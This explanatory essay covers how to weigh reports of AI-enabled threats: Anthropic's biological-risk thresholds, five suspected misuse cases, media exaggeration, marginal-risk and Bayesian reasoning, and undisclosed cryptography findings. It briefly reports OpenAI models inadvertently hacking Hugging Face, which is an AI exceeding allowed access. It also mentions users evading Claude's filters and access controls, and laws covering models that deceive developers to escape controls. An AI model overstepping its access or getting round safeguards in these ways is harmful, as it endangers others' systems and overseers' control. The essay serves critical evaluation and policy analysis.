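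When a company says it "cannot rule out" a danger, it means only that its tests left some doubt. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million, and a model that has crossed the threshold would cause $2 billion of damage on average without them. The safeguards are worth buying if there is more than a 2.5 percent chance that the model has crossed it, so a company could buy them while thinking the model was almost certainly harmless. The decision is not evidence that the model can help anyone make a weapon, let alone that anyone has tried.

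Opus 4 was one of the models in Hong's trial, with its safety filters off. The results suggest that a headline calling Opus 4 a bioweapons tool would have gone well beyond the evidence. But the trial could not rule out a doubling of success, so it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful.

In November 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 with the same level of safeguards. By April 2026, test results for the lower threshold were clearer, and the company judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's documentation.

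In 2025, doubt about whether a model had crossed the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to act as if it had. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, even though it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It added protections against both kinds of weapon anyway, which reduced the practical difference between the two decisions. gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases these verdicts toward "not crossed".

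The definition of the upper threshold had also changed a few weeks earlier. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, the old version described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version required a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. A model could easily meet the old definition without meeting the new one, so the timing deserves suspicion, though nobody has shown that the change altered a verdict.

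Anthropic placed Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below the upper threshold, and released the model to the public as Fable 5.1 with added restrictions on biology (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions). An outside review by MCNAIR found that the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on experts' opinions that the model lacked good strategic judgment and original ideas. Such opinions may be right, but they are hard for others to reproduce. When Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

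### The five cases in Anthropic's September report

Tests of this kind cannot show whether anyone is trying to use AI for a weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases that it thought were the first public evidence of possible misuse of this kind from any private company:

- Someone asked Claude for help with a grant application to study a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute. Claude's filters blocked the requests. The service that had supplied access later began sending refused questions to other companies' models, and Claude helped edit the project's research papers.
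- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application about relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The project focused on weakening such a virus.
- A researcher used Claude to build a catalog of venom toxins and software for redesigning them, with the stated aim of finding new medicines.
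- A researcher who was redesigning toxins on a computer for a national program told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic relied on the subject of the work, the institutions involved and the users' efforts to hide, which included disguising their locations and, in some cases, using anonymous email addresses. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in the regions concerned, so a scientist there who wanted help with a vaccine would also have to hide. The link to a military institute is stronger evidence, although armies also pay for research on protecting their soldiers. The vague progress reports suggest that the users were keeping something secret, but don't show what it was.

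Anthropic pointed out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons program believed they were doing ordinary or defensive research. That is a good reason not to accept an innocent explanation automatically. The same reasoning can also lead to the mistake American analysts made about Iraq's aluminum tubes, when they treated an innocent explanation as a cover story. If harmless research and disguised weapons research look the same, the appearance of the research cannot be evidence of a weapon.

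The company did not make that mistake. It wrote that the users were working scientists and that "we do not assert that they intended harm". In its view, the cases showed that institutions connected to hostile states were doing risky research and getting around its access controls, but not that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to such institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. By the five grades of evidence, the cases show that Claude helped with research that someone might misuse, but do not establish that anyone used it for harm.

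Outsiders could verify almost none of this. Anthropic withheld the names, the countries and many of the scientific details, and it published no conversations. It shared some findings with governments and other AI companies, but none of them appears to have confirmed a case in public. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a critic on X who complained that the claims "cannot be verified". The critic was right, but Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the details, since naming a scientist who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

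Anthropic concluded that companies should check who their users are, keep records of users' conversations and offer the most powerful biology tools only to approved customers. Those measures would help against the evasion it described, and would also help Anthropic shut out resellers who cost it money.

### How the cases became bioweapons

Many headlines dropped Anthropic's uncertainty about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* began by reporting that researchers had used the models for that purpose. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quoted the company's statement about intent only near the end. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept the word "possible" but added "Iran-linked cases" to the headline.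 However, the report's only weapons case from Yemen, where Iran backs the Houthi rebels, concerned missiles, not biology.

McPhillips was also careful about intent in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. But the article described all 35 research projects as potentially concerning, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary science. Specialists also made mistakes. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprinted newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, presented the five cases as proof that "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm".

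Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban "superintelligent" AI, responded to the report by complaining that the country was relying on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams. His point about voluntary controls was fair, but the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made five uncertain cases of laboratory and computer research sound like nearly finished weapons.

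Jetelina's main scientific point was more cautious than her account of the cases. She wrote that AI had helped people acquire knowledge faster, but that someone would still have to grow and handle a dangerous organism. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reported that a fair number of scientists considered existing protections sufficient.

National security specialists seem more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. Because that answer covers both the present and the future, the figure does not show how many thought AI already raised the risk. Bettelheim and Owens also quote Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center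 for Health Security, who wanted the public to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful American models for major national security risks. Government reviewers could examine the conversations and test results that Anthropic cannot safely publish, but in September 2026 companies were still consulting the government about such risks only voluntarily.

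## How to judge a report of an AI threat

Much of the argument over GTG-1002 and Mythos was about Anthropic's motives. A speaker's interests do affect how far to trust them, but most reports also contain evidence that a reader can judge without trusting anyone. It is better to start with the claim and consider the speaker only where the evidence doesn't settle it.

### What the AI adds

Many threat claims describe something that people could already do without AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. They were writing about open models, but the idea applies to any model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps, which an example about scam emails can illustrate:

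1. Specify the threat. Criminals use a chatbot to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords.
2. Find out how large the problem was already. Criminals wrote such emails long before chatbots.
3. Look at the existing defenses. Email services block most scams, and browsers warn people about fake websites.
4. Measure what the model adds. It may write better emails in more languages.
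5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. A filter that checks the sender and the links works no matter who wrote the text.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty. Perhaps the criminals will also use AI to disguise the links.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that some disagreements arose because studies had covered different steps in assessing risk. A researcher who has done only the fourth step and one who has done only the fifth can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. More than two years later, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

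*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper, takes the fifth step further. It argues that the best defenses are often outside the model. A chatbot asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the user is a marketer or a thief, but an email service can detect that the same message went to 10,000 strangers. If this is right, a test in which a chatbot answers a harmful request shows much less about the danger than people assume. The argument is strongest for threats like scams, where defenders get constant practice. It is weaker for biological weapons, because pandemics do too much harm for a society to learn to stop them through repeated failures.

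Marginal risk can also mislead if each model is compared only with the previous one. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. Every developer could truthfully report that its release added little, but after ten releases attackers would succeed about 2.6 times as often. A comparison with people who have no AI would reveal the increase. The 2026 framework adds that a comparison at release is not enough, because other people can later train an open model further and weaken its protections. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new test.

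A more basic objection is that waiting for this kind of evidence can take too long. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points out that people used the language of evidence-based policy to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. Both dangers turned out to be real, so these cases show the harm excessive doubt can do, but not how often doubt is mistaken. The paper doesn't conclude that governments should believe every warning. It proposes that the first AI rules make companies and regulators look for evidence, and it lists 15 goals for such rules. Requiring someone to collect evidence makes it much more reasonable to demand it.

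### Eight questions to ask

A question is useful if true reports and false ones tend to give different answers to it. These eight do so for most kinds of AI threat:

1. Which grade of evidence is this? A chatbot can write a frightening plan whether or not the plan would work, so the plan is weak evidence of danger. A completed attack is much harder to produce by accident. The headline should also claim no higher grade than the evidence reaches.
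2. What is the baseline? If people do just as well with a search engine, the danger was there before the model. The most informative comparison is between two groups that differ only in whether they had the AI.
3. What is the denominator? A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts can produce the same screenshot as one that succeeds every time. A rare success may still matter if failures cost nothing, which is more often true of hacking than of making explosives.
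4. What did humans do? In many demonstrations an expert chooses the target, corrects the model's mistakes and recognizes the right answer when it appears. Such a demonstration may show that AI saves experts time, but it is poor evidence that a beginner could do the same.
5. Can an outsider check? Anyone can write a convincing story about an attack. Someone who also publishes the file fingerprints and server addresses risks exposure if the story is false, so people with false stories are less likely to publish them.
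6. Has a rival, a victim or a government confirmed it? Rivals would often rather deny a competitor's claim, and victims would rather keep quiet, so their agreement carries weight. But they must have evidence of their own. A government that repeats what a company told it has confirmed nothing.
7. Does the report state failures and limits? People who want to impress an audience tend to leave out what went wrong. General caveats such as "results may vary" are easy to add to any report, whereas specific failures are informative. AISI stated that its test networks had no active defenders, which made Mythos look more dangerous. It also stated that it had stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when the model was still improving, which made Mythos look less dangerous.
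8. What would the speaker have said if the finding had been the opposite? A company that would have announced a danger either way has given its audience only cheap talk. Microsoft and OpenAI passed this test in 2024, when they reported that state hackers were using ChatGPT but had achieved nothing significant with it.

Admissions that embarrass the speaker are also more credible, because the speaker has little reason to invent them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission would have been more convincing if the hack had not already been public.

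Missing confirmation counts for more against a report as time passes. The day after Anthropic announced GTG-1002, Mike Bell, founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, listed the confirmation he hoped to see in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*: technical traces, statements from the affected organizations, government agreement about who was responsible, analysis by outside researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic had detected the attack. He added that the absence of this evidence did not make the claim false. That was fair after one day, but most of the evidence has still not appeared in public after more than a year.

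### Signs that discriminate poorly

Some features of a report attract a lot of attention even though they are almost as common in true reports as in false ones, and commercial interest is the most important of these. Suppose that people who stand to gain are behind 75 percent of false reports and 70 percent of true ones. A reader who gives a report a 20 percent chance of being true should then lower that estimate only to about 19 percent after learning that its source stands to gain.

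Tone is a poor guide to whether a report is exaggerated. People who have found something dangerous tend to sound alarmed, and a company with a dangerous product has every reason to sound calm. Decimal places suggest careful measurement, but MIT Sloan's figure of 80.83 percent was unreliable. Wide coverage is also weak evidence, because many articles may all be based on one press release.

Secrecy is informative mainly when the speaker could have released some harmless piece of evidence, such as an error rate, and chose not to.

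### Adding up the evidence

Readers can combine the answers using Bayes' rule. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a security vendor announces that criminals are using an AI agent to steal from the payroll systems of dental practices. A dentist initially thinks a story like this has a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The vendor would probably publish such a story even if it had misread its data. Then a university finds that the agent can break into a copy of the payroll software, a result that is more likely if the story is true. An insurer finds thefts with the same pattern in its own records. Finally, investigators look for a log entry that the agent usually leaves and do not find it.

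| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The vendor's report | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| The university's test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| The insurer's records | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 30 to 4 | 88% |
| No log entry | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 18.75 to 4 | 82% |

The missing log entry makes the story only slightly less likely to be true, because careful criminals often delete their traces. If the agent always left the entry and nobody could delete it, its absence would refute the story.

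The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the insurer had read the vendor's report and labeled some old thefts to match, its records would add no evidence, and the final probability would be 48 percent instead of 82.

All of these numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. A second dentist who agrees about every ratio but starts at 5 percent ends at about 50 percent. The calculation is still useful because the two dentists can see that they disagree about the starting point and not about the university or the insurer.

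### Belief and action

The dentist can take precautions before deciding whether the story is true. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 2 percent (1 in 50). A second password for the payroll system might cost about 1, so the dentist should have added it when the probability was 20 percent, before the university and the insurer had done any work. Going back to paper checks might cost 45, which would be worthwhile only above 90 percent, so even all of the evidence in the table does not justify it.

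An official can reasonably order a precaution and still call the evidence for a threat weak. Officials who feel they must sound certain to act are likely to exaggerate the threat.

The rule is easy to abuse because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution. If somebody says that the loss would be 50,000 instead of 50, the same precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 0.002 percent, instead of 2 percent. The size of the loss therefore needs evidence as much as its probability does, and so does the assumption that the precaution works. With a loss of 50, a password that stops only half of the thefts is worth using when the probability of theft is above 4 percent.

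### The questions applied to five cases

| Case | Grade of evidence | Baseline | Denominator | What humans did | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Use for harm, with some break-ins | None, only a guess that the work would have taken ten people | Up to 4 break-ins among about 30 targets | Built the program and approved the main steps | None in public |
| MIT Sloan's ransomware paper | Use for harm by some gangs | None | Attacks by ten gangs only | Not examined | Readers could redo the arithmetic, and the claim failed |
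| Mythos | Tasks completed in tests, and real flaws found | Earlier and rival models | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings confirmed, for all Claude models | Set up the tests and reviewed some of the findings | AISI, security firms and software maintainers |
| Boko Haram study | Use for harm | None | 27 former members | Fighters and foreign trainers applied the advice | None in public |
| Novice laboratory trial | Direct test of uplift, with no significant difference found | The internet without AI | 4 of 77 people with chatbots, 5 of 76 without | All the laboratory work | Published methods and a later study of the notebooks |

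The reports about real attackers have no baseline, and the ones with a baseline come from tests. This is hard to avoid because researchers can't randomly assign terrorists to use a search engine instead of AI. But a claim such as "AI made this group more dangerous" needs both kinds of evidence, and so far people have mostly had to combine a real case from one study with a measurement from another.

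A publisher's stake in a claim is a poor guide to the claim's reliability. Anthropic had more to gain from Mythos than MIT Sloan had from its paper, yet the claims about Mythos hold up much better because other people could test them. Anthropic also published the account of GTG-1002, which nobody outside the company can confirm. It would therefore be a mistake to trust or distrust both reports equally because they came from Anthropic.

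### A claim that outsiders can't yet check

When a browser connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out. This is safe only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Engineers are gradually replacing today's methods with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems and should also resist future quantum computers.

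On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

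Anthropic had published a different result five days earlier, and many people confused the two. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, and outsiders could examine it. Amid rumors of AI breakthroughs, cryptographers had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (Otto, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, 2026). Several of its members had received the work two weeks before publication. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than attacks that were already hopelessly impractical. The attack mattered in theory because it showed that larger versions of the standards would gain security more slowly than people had believed. Anthropic also reported that it had found no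 better attack on these systems that would run on ordinary computers, which is the kind of failure a careful report includes.

Nobody has published a comparable review of the secret findings, and the most important thing to know about them is how strong they are. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes a result that cryptographers would publish, even a sensational one, from a result that lets someone read real messages. The difference can be enormous. The best publicly known attack with ordinary computers on a common type of key, a 256-bit elliptic curve, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would astonish cryptographers, and they might well call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would need two weeks. The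 companies' statement is compatible with an improvement to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but presumably not with one to 2⁸⁰.

The phrase "with enough computing power" means little without a number. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Enough computing power would break any public-key system in use today, so the claim is frightening only if somebody could afford that much.

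Several organizations have supported the companies' account, but it is unclear how independent they are. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for codebreaking and code protection, referred to the discoveries when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". However, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner. Whitehouse's statement is strong evidence if British mathematicians checked the work, but it adds little to the NSA's if they only received a briefing.

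The two companies are rivals, so their separate discoveries would normally support each other. But they issued one statement after consulting the government about what to disclose, and they did not say whether they had found the same weakness.

Actions are better evidence here than statements. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. The security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, and that in March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting some certificates that depend on the elliptic curve P-256. Such changes are expensive, so companies would be unlikely to rush them for publicity. But the companies may all be reacting to the same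 government briefing, so their actions should not count as separate confirmations.

Outsiders have tried to guess the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA, another common method, might be safe for now. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume both were affected. Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" in their own way. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed three possible explanations: a better attack on ordinary computers, a better attack for quantum computers, or a better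 way to correct quantum computers' errors. He thought no public evidence favored any of them. Valsorda's reading is careful and fits the Chrome decision, but it is still an inference from the agency's wording.

The companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A report of dangerous mathematical ability makes their models look powerful. But the US government had reportedly asked them to pause this research, and they argued in their statement that slowing it would not stop adversaries. They benefit most if the public thinks the weaknesses are serious enough to justify the research but not serious enough to justify restricting it. They described the weaknesses in roughly that way, though their description could be correct.

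On this evidence, the companies very probably found something real and new. It is unknown how close anyone is to reading private messages, and nothing published supports the rumors that banks were about to fail. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply during the week of warnings, but traders had no better information than anyone else.

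The right precaution depends little on the answer. Organizations had to adopt post-quantum cryptography anyway, so the burden of doing it sooner is small compared with the possible loss, although Soghoian warns that a rushed change can bring down important systems. Even the agencies that know the details reacted differently. The NSA asked for the switch to speed up immediately, while the NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. Most other people only need to install their software updates.

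The companies could prove more without revealing their methods. If they can break a type of key in practice, independent cryptographers could generate new keys and ask them to recover the secrets. A weakness that is only theoretical can't be demonstrated this way, so outsiders would have to read the proof or check a version of it by computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) made some earlier findings public, including an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The attack runs within hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can check whether it works. Publication was much safer because HAWK was not protecting any real systems.

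### Where better evidence could come from

Security companies already exchange technical traces of attacks, and AI companies could routinely publish more of theirs, as Anthropic did in September 2026. But the evidence of how much an AI did is in the company's records of prompts and answers, which may contain private data or working attack methods. An outside investigator could read these records in confidence and publish a conclusion about the AI's role, much as an auditor does with accounts the public never sees.

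The simplest way to improve reports of model tests is to list what every report must include. In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a list called STREAM for tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test represents, how they graded the answers, how hard they tried to get the best performance from the model, and how people scored on the same test. They should also say what results would have changed their conclusion, which is close to the last of the eight questions. Following the list would make a missing baseline obvious to any reader, though it would not fix a bad test.

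Outside evaluators can go further by running the tests themselves, but their value to the public depends on what they are allowed to publish. According to Constantin's summary of the Axios report, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than people realize, and the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, secret reviews may already be preventing harm, but they don't help outsiders judge the next warning, and companies can still describe their models' dangers in whatever way suits them.

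Incident-reporting laws fill only a small part of the gap. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only model theft or loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As Anthropic described it, GTG-1002 would not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and no loss of that size was reported.

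Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally. These summaries could be valuable because the cryptographic weaknesses came from unreleased models. But the law exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests. The public will get anonymous, combined information about incidents in a yearly report, starting in 2027.

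The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised to send a first report within two days for an infrastructure disruption, five days for a serious security breach and ten days for a death. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish these reports.

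Both laws are triggered by harm or something close to it, so they will produce little evidence about failed attacks, or about attackers who asked a chatbot for help and got nothing useful. Working out how often AI assistance made a difference requires counting those cases too, so even a complete record of AI-assisted disasters would not be enough.
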